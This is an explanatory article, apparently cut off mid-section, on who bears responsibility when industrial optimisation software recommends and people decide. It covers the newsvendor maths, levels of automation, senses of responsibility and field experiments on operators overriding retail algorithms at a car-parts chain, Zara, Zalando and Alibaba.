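# Who is responsible when industrial optimisation software advises and engineers decide

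## How an optimiser reaches a recommendation, and what responsibility for it can mean

Industrial optimisation software helps companies run warehouses, cooling plants, power stations and electricity grids, which are expensive to run badly. This software, called an optimiser, searches for the action that scores best on a stated objective, such as lowest cost, within stated constraints, such as the size of a warehouse. Often it only produces a recommendation, which takes effect if a person, called the operator, carries it out or approves it. The operator may be a buyer, a stock planner or an engineer in a control room. In other cases, the software's decisions take effect automatically and people supervise.

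Several parties now share a decision that one experienced planner or engineer used to make. The vendor writes the optimiser, the customer's engineers and managers set its goals and limits, and the operator follows or overrides its recommendation. When the result is bad, each can blame the others, sometimes with good reason, because each made some of the choices that led to it.

### From data to recommendation

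A stock optimiser begins with records of past sales, prices, deliveries on the way and promotions that someone has entered in a calendar. A forecasting model uses these to estimate demand, ideally as a range of possible values with probabilities rather than a single figure. The objective assigns a cost to each kind of error, such as ordering too much or too little. Constraints rule out orders that the company cannot or does not want to place. A solver then searches the remaining orders for the best one, which the planner sees as a number on a screen.

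| Step | In stock ordering | Who usually settles it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Data | Sales history, prices, planned promotions | The customer's staff enter it; the vendor builds the link to the customer's systems |
| Forecast | Probable demand next period | The vendor picks the method; the customer's analysts may adjust it |
| Objective | Cost of a missed sale against cost of an unsold unit | The customer's managers, often starting from the vendor's default |
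| Constraints | Shelf space, budget, minimum order sizes | The customer's engineers; in a plant these include operating limits, bounds that the optimiser may not cross |
| Solution | The search for the best permitted order | The vendor |
| Recommendation | The quantity on the screen | The vendor designs the screen; the operator accepts, changes or rejects the number |

This split is typical, but contracts or in-house software teams can change it. People can easily mistake a business judgement in the objective for a technical setting. For example, a company's accounts show the margin on a missed sale, but not the future sales lost if the annoyed customer shops elsewhere next month. Unless someone estimates that loss, the software uses the vendor's default.

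### A stock order, with and without a promotion

The textbook case is the newsvendor problem. A seller orders once, before knowing demand, and leftovers lose value. The derivation in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Newsvendor Inventory Problem* turns on whether one more unit is worth buying. Suppose a missed sale costs 4 and an unsold unit costs 2. An extra unit then gains 4 if it sells and loses 2 if it doesn't, so it is worth buying as long as its chance of selling is at least 2/(4 + 2), or one third. Write F(Q) for the probability that demand is no greater than Q. The best order Q* is the one where

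F(Q*) = 4/(4 + 2) = 2/3.

If demand follows a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with mean 100 and standard deviation 20, the two-thirds point lies 0.43 standard deviations above the mean, so Q* = 100 + 0.43 × 20, or about 109 units. The same two-to-one ratio appears in one of the course's examples, in which a shop buys shoes at $40 a pair, sells them at $60 and clears the leftovers at $30.

The costs matter as much as the forecast. If a manager decides that a missed sale costs 8 once lost goodwill is counted, the best order rises to about 117 without any change in the data. Constraints also change the best order. MIT OpenCourseWare describes a newsstand whose best orders for three journals total 241 copies, but which has room for only 200. When the journals have the same prices and costs, as here, it is better to reduce the orders so that each journal is equally likely to sell out than to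 cut each order by the same percentage, as most people would. The chance of meeting all the demand for a journal then falls from 86% to about 72%. Some customers go without because of whoever set the limit at 200, not because the person ordering made a mistake.

Now let the planner with the recommendation of 109 hear of a promotion worth 30 extra units. If the forecast omits the promotion, mean demand is really 130 and the best order is 139. If the forecast already includes it, the mean of 100 stands, and so does the order of 109. The expected cost of a mismatch is 4 times the expected number of missed sales plus 2 times the expected number of unsold units. With the same spread of demand in both cases, it comes to:

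| | Planner follows (109) | Planner overrides (139) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Forecast omits the promotion | 93 | 44 |
| Forecast already includes it | 44 | 79 |

The override is therefore right in one case and wrong in the other, though the planner may see the same screen in both. If the choice is only between these two orders, adding the full 30 is better only when the chance of an omission is above roughly 42%. At even odds, an intermediate order of about 126 is better than either. Finding out which case applies is cheap, but whether the planner can do so depends on what the vendor and the customer chose to display.

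Who is accountable for the extra cost depends on how it arose. In the case of the omitted promotion, the planner approves 109 and runs out of stock. If the marketing department was supposed to enter the promotion and forgot, marketing is accountable. If the company employs planners to catch such omissions, the planner is accountable too. If marketing entered the promotion but the vendor's data link dropped it, the vendor owes an explanation. In the other case, the forecast already includes the promotion and the planner orders 139 anyway. The planner is accountable for that decision, but if the screen showed only "109" without listing what went into it, the people who approved the screen are accountable as well.

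*What's my role?* (2024), a paper on modelling responsibility for safety-critical AI, lists ways organisations fail to assign duties properly, such as leaving a duty unassigned, assigning it twice, or not communicating it. The promotion example shows all three. If no one is responsible for entering promotions, the forecast omits them. If marketing and the planner are both responsible, the company counts the promotion twice and orders 139. If no one has told the planner who is responsible, the planner has to guess.

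A fair review has to look at what the planner could have known on the day, because the outcome alone doesn't show whether the decision was right. An order set by the two-thirds rule leaves unsold stock in two periods out of three, which is the right rate given the costs. A planner who rightly raises the order to 139 will therefore usually have leftovers, though fewer than one who does so wrongly, and a manager who grades planners on leftovers will punish both.

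### Who decides and who acts

The stock planner above works in advisory mode: the software recommends, and a person decides and acts. Under direct control the software's decisions take effect without approval of each one, while people supervise. Researchers have been grading the territory between manual work and full automation for decades. The usual starting point is Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a study of remotely controlled underwater vehicles. A shorter scale, from the human-factors researchers Endsley and Kiris, has five levels, and *You Shall Not Pass!* (2026) adapts it to ask where software developers draw the line on AI autonomy. For a stock order the levels look like this:

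1. The planner decides and places the order without help.
2. The software suggests a quantity; the planner decides and places the order.
3. The software works out the order and places it once the planner agrees.
4. The software places the order unless the planner stops it.
5. The software decides and places the order, and the planner has no part in it.

In the terms of *You Shall Not Pass!*, sign-off changes from required to optional between levels 3 and 4. Levels 2 and 3 are advisory mode, and levels 4 and 5 are direct control, although even at level 5 an industrial company normally has someone watching the whole system.

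A single ladder of automation leaves out differences between functions. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, grade four functions separately: gathering information, analysing it, deciding and acting. A stock system may fully automate gathering and analysing information without automating action at all. Monitoring is a separate issue. *Humanwashing* (2026), a critique of the phrase "human in the loop", traces the loop to early diagrams of remote control, in which a sensor, a controller and an actuator form a circuit that a person can join. A system that gathers information from many places to support a decision has no such circuit, so describing a person as "in the loop" doesn't establish whether they can change anything.

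More automation does not have to mean less human control. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (2026) summarises Ben Shneiderman's proposal to treat the two as separate dimensions and aim for high levels of both. An industrial example would be software that adjusts cooling valves every few minutes within operating limits that engineers set and can tighten, with a switch that returns the plant to manual control. In *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures*, Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues (2025) call for a similar arrangement in power grids, railways and air traffic. Even under what they call full AI-based control, the system must be able to fall back to lower levels of automation after a fault so that people can intervene in detail.

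The levels also may not describe what people do. Jamieson and Skraaning, replying to Kaber, agree with him that such models may not capture how operators behave in complex systems, and that their predictions fit real observations frustratingly badly. A level describes what operators and software are permitted to do. A planner who has 400 recommendations to approve in a morning is formally at level 3 but, for most of them, works at level 4. Anyone assigning responsibility needs to know the planner's workload as well as the level.

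### Five senses of "responsible"

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart used a story about a drunken sea captain, retold in Johnson's *Responsibility*, to show that the word "responsible" has several meanings. As captain, he was responsible for his passengers' safety. He got drunk every night and was responsible for the loss of the ship, though he maintained that the winter storms were responsible. The courts held him responsible in another sense. Hart drew four senses from the story: the duties of a role, causation, liability, and the mental capacity to answer for one's conduct. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) adapts this list to AI systems, taking capacity for granted and adding moral responsibility. Industrial software calls for a slightly different list of five senses.

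Causing an outcome is the broadest sense of responsibility. Porter and colleagues set a deliberately low threshold, counting something as a cause if it is a necessary element of a set of conditions that together suffice for the outcome. By that test, the stock-out after the omitted promotion has many causes, including marketing's silence, the forecasting model and the planner's click. Things as well as people can be causes, so the software can be responsible in this sense, but not in any of the others. It can have tasks, but it is not a legal person and cannot owe anyone a duty.

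Decision authority is the recognised right to make or stop a decision. Hart's list does not include it under that name, but it comes up repeatedly in disputes about optimisers. A planner who may change any order has this authority, while one who needs a manager's permission to depart from the recommendation has much less of it, whatever their job title.

Accountability is the duty to explain an outcome and bear its consequences, inside an organisation or before a regulator. The accountable person is often senior to the one who made the decision. For example, the head of supply chain has to explain empty shelves to the board even if they had no part in the order.

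Professional duty is what an engineer or other specialist owes by virtue of the role, whether or not anything has gone wrong yet. Johnson notes that many professional associations write such duties into codes of conduct. She adds that they are hard to apply because a large program may run to millions of lines, and no single person understands all of it. An engineer can still have a duty to test the part they configured. Porter and colleagues sensibly suggest assigning a duty only if it is clear, suits the context, is achievable with the support available, and does not conflict with the person's other tasks.

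Liability is a legal duty to compensate for loss or harm. In common-law countries, a negligence claim requires a duty of care, a breach of that duty, harm caused by the breach, and harm of a kind the duty covers. With few exceptions, a contract creates duties only between its parties. A retailer may therefore have a contractual claim against its vendor over a broken data link, while the retailer's disappointed customers have no such claim against the vendor.

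A party can be responsible in one of these senses without being responsible in the others. Causing a loss is normally necessary for liability or blame, but never enough for either. Someone who contributed nothing to the harm can still be liable, because the law can hold one party responsible for another's conduct, as *What's my role?* points out. The standard example is an employer who pays for an employee's negligence. In the promotion case, the planner might have authority over the order, the head of supply chain might be accountable for it, and the vendor might be liable for the failed link, so each could correctly be called responsible in a different sense.

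### Following too readily and refusing too readily

People trust recommendations too much in some cases and too little in others. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. The psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested it in 1999 with a simulated flight task. Participants with an automated aid missed events that it failed to flag, and some followed its prompts even when their other instruments contradicted the aid.

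The concept is hard to apply because it depends on how much checking is enough. In the stock example, catching an omitted promotion saves about 49. If one forecast in a hundred has such an omission, a check is worth about 0.5 per order on average. If costs are in euros, that probably doesn't cover the planner's time, and approving orders unchecked is a sensible policy even though some approvals will look foolish. Checking is worth much more where one wrong approval could damage a turbine. A single bad approval therefore doesn't prove automation bias, and a charge of it should rest on some estimate of how often the software errs and what an error costs.

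Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject an algorithm's advice even when it is better than one's own judgement. Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey named it in 2015. In their experiments, people who had watched a forecasting model make mistakes became less willing to bet on it over a human forecaster, even when they had seen it do better. But Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore reported in 2019 that people often gave advice more weight when they believed it came from an algorithm.

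A more basic objection to applying laboratory results to industry is that a planner may know something the forecast omits, such as a promotion they have just heard about. In the laboratory, the person and the model usually have the same information, so refusing better advice is plainly an error. In industry, a low adherence rate (the share of recommendations that operators follow) can reflect aversion or useful knowledge, and field experiments with retail planners try to tell the two apart.

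### Blame with too little control

*The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) addresses cases where nobody could have foreseen what a machine would do. It starts from the principle that people are responsible only for what they control. With an ordinary machine, the operating manual specifies how the machine behaves, and an operator who uses it within that specification accepts responsibility for the results. If the machine departs from the specification, responsibility returns to the manufacturer. This division fails for a machine that keeps learning after delivery, because its rules of behaviour are no longer the ones the manufacturer shipped, and the operator cannot predict them either.

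Matthias's industrial example is a lift system in an office tower that learns traffic patterns by trial and error. One day it strands an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses a meeting, which proves costly. The manufacturer may be able to prove that waiting times will approach the best possible over the long run, but it can't guarantee the result of any one trip, and errors are part of how such a system learns. Matthias thinks human supervision would help little, since sixteen lifts serving ninety floors involve too many variables for a person to control in real time. He concludes that nobody has enough control over the system to deserve the blame.

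The two-thirds rule creates no such gap, because anyone can recompute 109 from its inputs. A forecast that retrains itself every night comes closer to creating one, and software that also places the orders comes closer still. A person's signature doesn't necessarily close the gap if that person has no way to judge what they are signing.

Friedman, in *Responding to the (techno) Responsibility Gap(s)*, sorts philosophers into those who doubt that such gaps exist, those who accept them without much concern, and those who think them a real problem. The reply most relevant to companies is Kiener's argument, in *AI and Responsibility*, that AI produces an abundance of responsible people. In his view, people must answer for a harm if they caused it and had an obligation to guard against harm of that type, even if they were not at fault. He borrows the case of a lorry driver who, through bad luck,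 runs over a child. The driver is not to blame, but he owes the family an account. By the same standard, the lift's designers and testers owe the executive an account, and the building's managers may too.

That seems right but incomplete, and it suits organisations, which can demand explanations without first finding a culprit. However, Kiener asks who has to give reasons, which is a somewhat different question from Matthias's about who can justly take the blame. A blameless person's reasons may amount to little more than "I did my best", and six people could each say that without making up for the executive's missed meeting.

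When responsibility is unclear, an organisation may assign it to whoever was closest to what went wrong. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called this person the "moral crumple zone" because, like the part of a car that deforms in a crash, the human operator absorbs the blame for the failure of a system they had little control over. Porter and colleagues discuss this idea and its legal equivalent, the "liability sink", the person who is easiest to sue. Their main example is the Uber test car that killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018. Only the safety driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment, was held criminally liable, despite well-documented engineering failures at Uber. Medicine offers a closer parallel to advisory software. A doctor who follows a wrong recommendation may bear all the liability, so one study advised health services to use only tools that present information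 without making recommendations until product liability law changes.

The Uber case also shows a problem with the "crumple zone" argument, since by the same account the driver had certainly been negligent. The term can become an excuse for someone who had the means to prevent the harm and didn't use them, and fault is often a matter of degree. Porter and colleagues suggest asking whether the operator could practically have acted otherwise and understood the situation well enough. A legal duty of human oversight, such as European law imposes for some high-risk AI systems, does not answer those questions by itself, because a company can appoint an overseer without providing the means to oversee. A planner who had the promotions calendar open, an edit button and ten minutes to spare can fairly take much of the blame for ordering 109, but it is much harder to blame one who saw only the number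 and whose bonus depended on following the recommendations.

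## Retail planners who may overrule the software

Retail is a good place to test whether operators should overrule an optimiser, because a chain can follow the software in some shops and its planners in others, then compare profits. An American chain that sells replacement car parts did this, and Saravanan Kesavan and Tarun Kushwaha analysed the results in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power* (2020).

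### Ignoring the buyers in some shops

Buyers at a car-parts chain decide which parts each shop stocks. A car model has about 30,000 parts, most of which fit no other model, and a customer whose car has broken down won't wait for a back order. According to George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* (2021), the chain built a tool that forecast demand for each part in each shop from local car registrations, weather and product history. The tool flagged weak sellers for removal. Buyers could veto these removals, and vetoed more than half.

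The company wanted to know whether buyers overruled the tool out of stubbornness or useful knowledge. For each part that the tool had flagged in at least 30 shops, the company randomly picked about 15% of those shops and followed the tool's recommendation there, whatever the buyer wanted. In the rest, the buyer's decision stood. The company compared the same part across shops, so a buyer's preference for better-selling parts can't distort the result. The main analysis covers 4,397 parts and 2,815 shops over 12 months.

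Profit here means the margin on each part's sales in each shop, minus the cost of holding the stock, which the company put at 25% of the part's cost. The main analysis also included what leftover stock earned after a removal.

On average, the buyers' overrides cut profitability by 5.77% on the parts that the tool had flagged, not across the whole chain. Overrides raised profitability by more than 23% for parts in their growth stage, which are new to the market, but lowered it for mature and declining parts. The average was negative because most car parts are mature or declining.

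The evidence for the life-cycle split is also statistically stronger than the evidence for the 5.77% average loss. In most of the robustness checks, the average loss is significant only at the lenient 10% level, while the reversal for growth parts is significant at the 1% level in every check.

### What a buyer can know that the tool can't

Kesavan and Kushwaha attribute this to buyers' private information. While a car is under warranty, its owner takes it to a dealer, and the dealer gets parts from manufacturers such as Bosch. An independent retailer therefore has almost no sales history for a new part, but the manufacturer can already see how often it fails. Buyers confirmed in interviews that they talk to these suppliers all the time. For a ten-year-old part, the retailer's own records already contain most of what a supplier could tell it, so an override mainly adds the buyer's habits.

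This is plausible, but the pattern also has a more mundane explanation. The tool could only propose removing parts, so an override always meant keeping one. A buyer who knew nothing and just disliked removing parts would appear to make good decisions about new parts, whose sales are about to rise, and bad decisions about parts whose sales are declining.

A later experiment gives better evidence that the information is real. It took place at a spare-parts chain whose merchants could adjust the demand forecast that an inventory algorithm used to set stock levels. *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs* (Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele, 2025) reports that these adjustments raised profit by 4.92% on average compared with leaving the algorithm alone, an effect in the opposite direction to the 2020 result.

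The web appendix, in which Kesavan and colleagues cover 17,476 products and 24 merchants, sets out when an adjustment helps. Write ε for the algorithm's error (forecast minus true demand) and η for the merchant's change to the forecast. The variance of the new error is

var(ε + η) = var(ε) + var(η) + 2cov(ε, η).

The merchant always adds some noise, var(η). The change reduces the total only if cov(ε, η) is below −½var(η), meaning that merchants tend to push the forecast against its error, and by enough to pay for their own noise. In the experiment they added 2,361 in variance, but the covariance was −2,065. Twice that is a reduction of 4,130, so the net effect was a fall of about 1,768. A merchant with a blanket preference for more stock would shift every forecast the same way and produce no covariance at all. (Pulling extreme forecasts back towards the average would produce some, so private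 information may not deserve all the credit.)

The top fifth of products by gross margin accounted for 97% of the total improvement. In four of the five lowest tenths, the merchants' adjustments lost money, though in one of those four the loss was too small to distinguish from chance.

In the experiment that found a loss, buyers replaced the software's decision, while in the one that found a gain, they corrected one input and let the software do the rest. The results fit the advice that people should correct inputs and leave outputs alone, but they aren't a clean test of it because the tools and the ranges of products also differed.

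Theory gives a similar picture of where human judgement helps. Chen, Hu and Li (2022), in *Algorithmic Decision-Making Safeguarded by Human Knowledge*, study what happens when a person caps an algorithm's decision. In their example, a petrol station's software recommends $5.10 a gallon while the station round the corner charges $4.80, so the manager caps the price at $5.00. If the algorithm keeps improving with more data and the cap doesn't, the cap eventually adds nothing. It can still help when the algorithm lacks domain knowledge such as a competitor's price, uses the wrong model of demand, or learns from contaminated data. A new car part is a different case because the algorithm doesn't yet have the data it needs to improve.

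### Habit, pressure and easy cases

Some overrides have little to do with information. The fashion chain Zara introduced software for clearance sales after a pilot in 2008 raised revenue by 5.8%. Each week the software recommended a price for every group of similar garments, and a manager for each country made the final decision. Managers' incentive pay was proportional to revenue, so Zara expected them to follow advice that maximised revenue.

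Managers at Zara often overruled the software's price recommendations. *Believing in Analytics* (Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca, 2023) used 374,366 observations from seven sales campaigns, which covered 56 countries at the start and 84 by the end. In the winter 2010 campaign, adherence to the recommendations was 61.0% in countries where Zara owned the shops and 46.4% in franchise countries. Managers commonly cut prices that the software recommended leaving unchanged. The median recommendation was no markdown, while the median decision was a cut of about 20%.

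Before they had the software, managers marked down a garment if its stock seemed likely to outlast the sale, and merged price groups to have fewer prices to set. They seem to have kept doing both. In Zara's own shops, each extra week that the stock would take to sell raised the probability of an override by about 0.9 percentage points, and each extra price group raised it by 2.6 points. Franchise managers overrode slightly less when their workload was heavier, perhaps because they were happy to leave the work to the software.

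The screen encouraged the old habit because its designers had copied the layout of the earlier reports, which featured stock and speed of sales. In 2011 Zara added the revenue measure that the software was maximising, with no clear effect on adherence. In 2012 it added the manager's own figure from the same week a year earlier, and adherence in the franchises rose by about 9.5 points. The revenue measure apparently raised adherence only once managers had something to compare it with. The evidence is weaker than in the car-parts case, since Zara changed every country's screen at once and the comparison group, the managers of its own shops, were among those who had asked for the changes. Nobody randomised the overrides either, so the study explains why managers deviated but doesn't measure the effect of each deviation on revenue.

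Managers can also override the software to suit other people's interests. *How human intervention can improve predictive analytics' performance*, an article in FM magazine by Jen Choi, Ewelina Forker and colleagues, describes a car-parts retailer where managers overrode 48% of stocking recommendations in one product category. Only 7% of overrides in company-owned shops meant stocking less than the software advised, compared with 37% in independently owned shops. The managers said the independent owners seemed more careful with cash and saw the software as a ploy to sell them more parts. Managers gave way to these owners, and stocking decisions got worse.

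The evidence from convenience stores is more favourable. Li, Wang and Xu (2025), in *Replenishment Recommendation in Convenience Stores*, compared stores of one chain that received ordering recommendations with stores that carried on as before. The software used only a moving average of past sales. Even so, the service level rose by 2.9% without extra stock, and managers spent 36.5% less time on ordering each day. Managers often ordered popular items earlier than advised or in larger quantities, and delayed orders for slow sellers. They told interviewers that they could anticipate demand earlier than the system could. Li and colleagues credit this discretion with making a crude algorithm good enough, which may be true. But all the stores that received recommendations also had discretion, so the 2.9% rise reflects the combined effect of the two.

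*The Value of Auto-Replenishment* (2022), the abstract of a talk on a similar system, reports that store managers complied least when the algorithm was most precise, and most when demand was erratic and their own judgement would have been most useful. It calls this the "compliance trap" and suggests that people rely on the software when a task looks hard and trust themselves when it looks easy. The managers whom Choi and colleagues studied were slightly better at choosing when to intervene. Their odds of overriding the software were 10% higher for a brand-new part than for a five-year-old one.

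### Telling good overrides from bad ones in advance

If some overrides help and others hurt, a company would like to tell them apart before acting on them. Zalando, the online fashion retailer, has tested this on a large scale. Its algorithm sets default prices separately for each country. Category managers, who follow fashion trends in a narrow field such as men's outdoor sportswear, can override it only by lowering the price, and they must apply the same discount in every country. These overrides covered about 7% of daily prices and 15% of revenue.

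In *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing*, Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues (2024) used the company's models to predict the profit margin at the manager's price and at the algorithm's price, then ranked proposed overrides by how the two margins compared. Their first experiment covered only the worse half of the ranking, 32,897 products in 12 countries, and blocked a random selection of the overrides for 15 days. Prices were 30% higher, revenue was 60% lower and profit was 237% higher where overrides were blocked than where they were allowed. The profit increase looks more dramatic than it is, probably because profit on these items was small to begin with, and for part of the sample it was negative.

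The second experiment covered about 650,000 products in eight countries for 13 days, and blocked all overrides in the treatment group, regardless of their predicted quality. Among the items that managers had tried to discount, revenue fell by 38% and profit showed no statistically significant change. This was because blocking the better-ranked half of the overrides reduced profit, while blocking the worse half seemed to raise it, though not significantly. Two weeks is also a short time in fashion, where a coat that doesn't sell at the higher price may need a deeper discount later.

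So the ranking works on average, but it relies on predictions from the company's own models. If a manager knows about a trend that those models have missed, the override will score poorly, and a filter might block the private information that the company employs the manager to supply. Huelden and colleagues suggest that good overrides often add permission instead. The algorithm works within safety limits, such as a maximum price change from one week to the next, which a manager can exceed. When the model also expects the lower price to pay off, the manager is mostly allowing a change that the limits would otherwise prevent.

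Planners without such a model can consider whether they are raising or lowering the forecast. In *Forecast value added in demand planning*, Goodwin and De Baets pooled about 147,000 forecasts from six studies and found that human adjustments improved accuracy for only just over half of products. Upward adjustments were more likely to reduce accuracy, while downward adjustments, especially large ones, typically improved it.

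### Why the best decision may be the wrong advice

Most optimisers calculate their recommendations as if someone will carry out every one. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet (2022), in *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice*, drop that assumption. In their model, the operator follows each recommendation with probability θ and otherwise does what they did before the software arrived. The policy that the company actually gets is

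actual policy = θ × (recommended policy) + (1 − θ) × (old policy).

The model ignores the operator's reasons. It makes no difference whether a planner distrusts algorithms or was simply out of the office.

Suppose a planner's old practice is one large order on Monday, which earns €100 a week. The optimiser finds a better plan worth €110, with a small order on Monday and a top-up on Thursday. The danger is a planner who places the small order and then, out of habit, skips the top-up. The shop runs out and earns only €60. If the planner follows each step with probability θ, expected earnings are

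100(1 − θ) + θ[110θ + 60(1 − θ)] = 100 − 40θ + 50θ².

The software could instead recommend a medium order on Monday with no top-up, which earns €105 if the planner follows it and €100 otherwise. The expected earnings are 100 + 5θ euros, where θ is the probability that the planner follows the recommendation.

| Adherence | Advise the two-step plan | Advise the medium order |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 40% | €92 | €102 |
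| 60% | €94 | €103 |
| 80% | €100 | €104 |
| 90% | €104.50 | €104.50 |
| 100% | €110 | €105 |

The two-step plan is the best decision, but recommending it is best only if adherence exceeds 90%. At 60%, roughly the rate in Zara's own shops, the advice leaves the company worse off than it was without the software. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet give an example in which the advice does worse than the old practice even at 94% adherence. They also prove that the loss can be arbitrarily large at any adherence rate strictly between 0% and 100%.

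The result depends on planners mixing the two policies step by step. If a planner either follows the whole plan or ignores it, the two-step plan has expected earnings of 100 + 10θ and is always the better advice. In the model, planners who override the software return to the old practice, which poorly describes a buyer who has just heard from a supplier. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet also give examples in which partial adherence beats both the software and the old practice, but only when neither is optimal.

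Companies can use the idea without the mathematics. In Alibaba's warehouses, Sun and colleagues changed the recommended box size for orders where workers were more likely than not to overrule it. Overrides fell by 19.3% and packing time by 4.5%.

### Do people still add anything?

Language models can read product descriptions and calendars, which the classical tools in these studies can't, and this might remove some of the planner's advantage. *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (Baek, Fu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark of 1,320 ordering problems, 720 with synthetic demand and 600 with real data, and compares a standard inventory formula, a language model and combinations of the two. On a normalised profit score, the formula averaged 0.445 and the model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, averaged 0.494. The highest score, 0.538, came from giving the model the formula's recommendation and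 letting the model override it. The model was better at detecting shifts in demand and lost deliveries, and could take into account that swimwear is seasonal. The formula was better at the arithmetic and less likely to treat noise as a trend.

They then had 69 participants play an ordering game in a classroom. Each person played three problems in random order, one under each of three divisions of authority.

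| Who orders | Average score |
| --- | --- |
| Formula alone | 0.376 |
| Person decides, with the formula's recommendation | 0.466 |
| Formula and language model, no person | 0.482 |
| Formula and language model, with a person giving guidance every four periods | 0.464 |
| Person decides, with the language model's recommendation and reasoning | 0.534 |

People who made the final decision did better than both automated systems. They helped most when the model was wrong about the situation, for example when it had not detected that a delivery was never going to arrive. People who could only give occasional guidance did no better than the model alone. This may be the study's most interesting result for anyone designing human oversight, because companies tend to give the staff who supervise automated systems roughly that role.

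An average gain could still come from weak players copying the AI and strong players ignoring it. Baek and colleagues therefore estimated how many individuals did better with the AI than either they or the AI would have done alone. Nobody played the same problem both with and without the AI, so they derived a lower bound by comparing groups. Suppose 70% of people working with the AI beat a score that the AI alone misses, and only 30% of people working without it do. Then at least 40% must have gained from the collaboration. In the real data, the bound was between 30% and 60%, depending on the problem.

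The participants were playing a game with three problems and did not have to deal with suppliers or shop owners. Newer models that are stronger than Gemini 3 Flash may also leave people less to correct. Still, the result conflicts with the common finding that teams of people and AI do worse than the better of the two alone.

### Judging a single override

The finding that overrides cost 5.77% on average doesn't justify disciplining a buyer for making one. Suppose buyers make 100 overrides, of which 90 concern mature parts and lose €10 each, while ten concern new parts and gain €40 each. The overrides lose €5 on average, even though ten of them were right. The average measures the effect of letting buyers override anything, so it is evidence about whoever chose that policy.

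The outcome of a single override is also weak evidence of whether it was right, as the leftovers in the stock-ordering example showed. If customers arrive independently, a part that sells on average once a year in a given shop won't sell at all in about 37% of years, and a buyer who correctly kept it would look wrong in those years. No one can see what would have happened in that shop under the recommendation, which is why the car-parts chain needed hundreds of thousands of comparisons to measure an effect of a few per cent.

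A company can fairly ask why the buyer departed from the advice. Whether or not the part then sells, "The supplier told me that dealers are ordering it heavily" is a good answer and "We've always stocked it" is a bad one. The buyer has to record the reason at the time, because almost anyone can find one afterwards. If the company has shown that overriding advice to remove mature parts loses money, and has asked for reasons, a buyer who keeps doing it is accountable for the habit even if no single case proves anything.

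Often other people share the accountability. Zara's managers answered for revenue, but the people who designed their screen chose to show them stock figures. The managers who stocked too little in independent shops were doing what the shop owners wanted, and someone above them had left that conflict of interest in place. A vendor that knows planners follow 60% of its recommendations, but still ships a plan that fails when they skip a step, can't blame the whole loss on the planners. In Zalando's first experiment, the company blocked some of the category managers' prices without their knowledge, so judging them on sales in those two weeks would have held them responsible for prices they hadn't set.

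Following a recommendation is also a decision. Choi and colleagues estimate that in about 10% of stocking decisions, managers did not override the software when they could probably have improved on its recommendation. Nobody had to explain those cases, because the records showed no override. If a company asks for reasons only when planners disagree with the software, agreeing is the safest choice for planners.

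## Alibaba's stock replenishment without a human override

If planners' overrides lose money, as they did at the American car-parts chain, a company may consider removing the option to override. Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce group, tried this. *AI vs. Human Buyers* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) describes the earlier system as advisory, because algorithms recommended how much to restock and buyers could ignore them. The new system had direct control over restocking. Its recommendations were final, so there was no buyer to explain a particular order.

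### Buyers against algorithms

From August 2020 to November 2021, Alibaba compared buyers with algorithms at Tmall Mart, its online supermarket, by having buyers order some products and algorithms order others. It had already run a trial at its Freshippo supermarkets in Shanghai. *When Retail Buyers Panic, A.I. Keeps Calm*, the Chicago Booth business school's account of the study, stresses that the algorithms made the final decisions in all cases.

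The first algorithm used reinforcement learning, in which software tries out many decisions, usually in a simulation, and learns to favour those that score well. It took in signals such as page views and social-media trends, but treated the retailer as the only decision-maker. The second algorithm also modelled the supplier's decisions. It combined reinforcement learning with fictitious play, a method from game theory in which each side repeatedly picks its best response to how the other has behaved so far. The algorithm could then learn how order size affects lead time (how long delivery takes) and fill rate (the share of the order that arrives).

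Liu and colleagues report that the algorithms had fewer stock-outs than the buyers while holding less stock. A retailer can usually improve one only by worsening the other. For goods that sell $10 million a day, Chicago Booth gives an estimated gain of $19 million a year from the first algorithm and $31 million from the second, or roughly 0.5% and 0.8% of sales. By the end of the study, algorithms restocked more than half of Tmall's products, and the number of products each buyer managed had fallen by 70%.

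If the algorithms were given steadier or simpler products from the start, those products account for some of the algorithms' advantage. Chicago Booth doesn't explain how Alibaba divided its products, but the eventual division was far from random, since algorithms ended up with all the slow-moving ones.

### Why bigger orders left emptier shelves

During the COVID-19 lockdowns, the products that people managed had both larger orders and more stock-outs. Linwei Xin, the study's academic author, attributes this mainly to lead times. When every retailer wants more stock at once, those who ask for the most wait the longest. As an illustration, he says an order twice the normal size might take 30% longer to arrive and have a 20% lower fill rate.

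Suppose a product sells 100 units a day and the warehouse has 1,000 left. A normal order of 1,000 would arrive in full after ten days, just as the stock runs out, but a worried buyer orders 2,000 instead.

| | Normal order | Doubled order |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Days until delivery | 10 | 13 |
| Units delivered | 1,000 | 1,600 |
| Days without stock | 0 | 3 |
| Sales lost while waiting | 0 | 300 |
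| Days of stock after delivery | 10 | 16 |

The buyer has no stock for three days and then too much. An algorithm that has learned how the supplier reacts can predict that the extra 1,000 units will delay the whole delivery. Liu and colleagues add that the buyers' panic led to the bullwhip effect, in which swings in orders grow larger as they move up the supply chain from shop to manufacturer.

The explanation is plausible, but large orders would also coincide with stock-outs if buyers ordered the most of whatever was selling out fastest. Panic buying can also be rational for a single retailer. Hau Lee, V. Padmanabhan and Seungjin Whang showed in 1997 that when a supplier rations scarce goods in proportion to orders, each customer has a reason to inflate its order. In the example, the buyer gets 600 more units than a calmer colleague would. Whether that was worth three days without stock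 depends on how long the shortage lasts.

### Ordering only the shortfall

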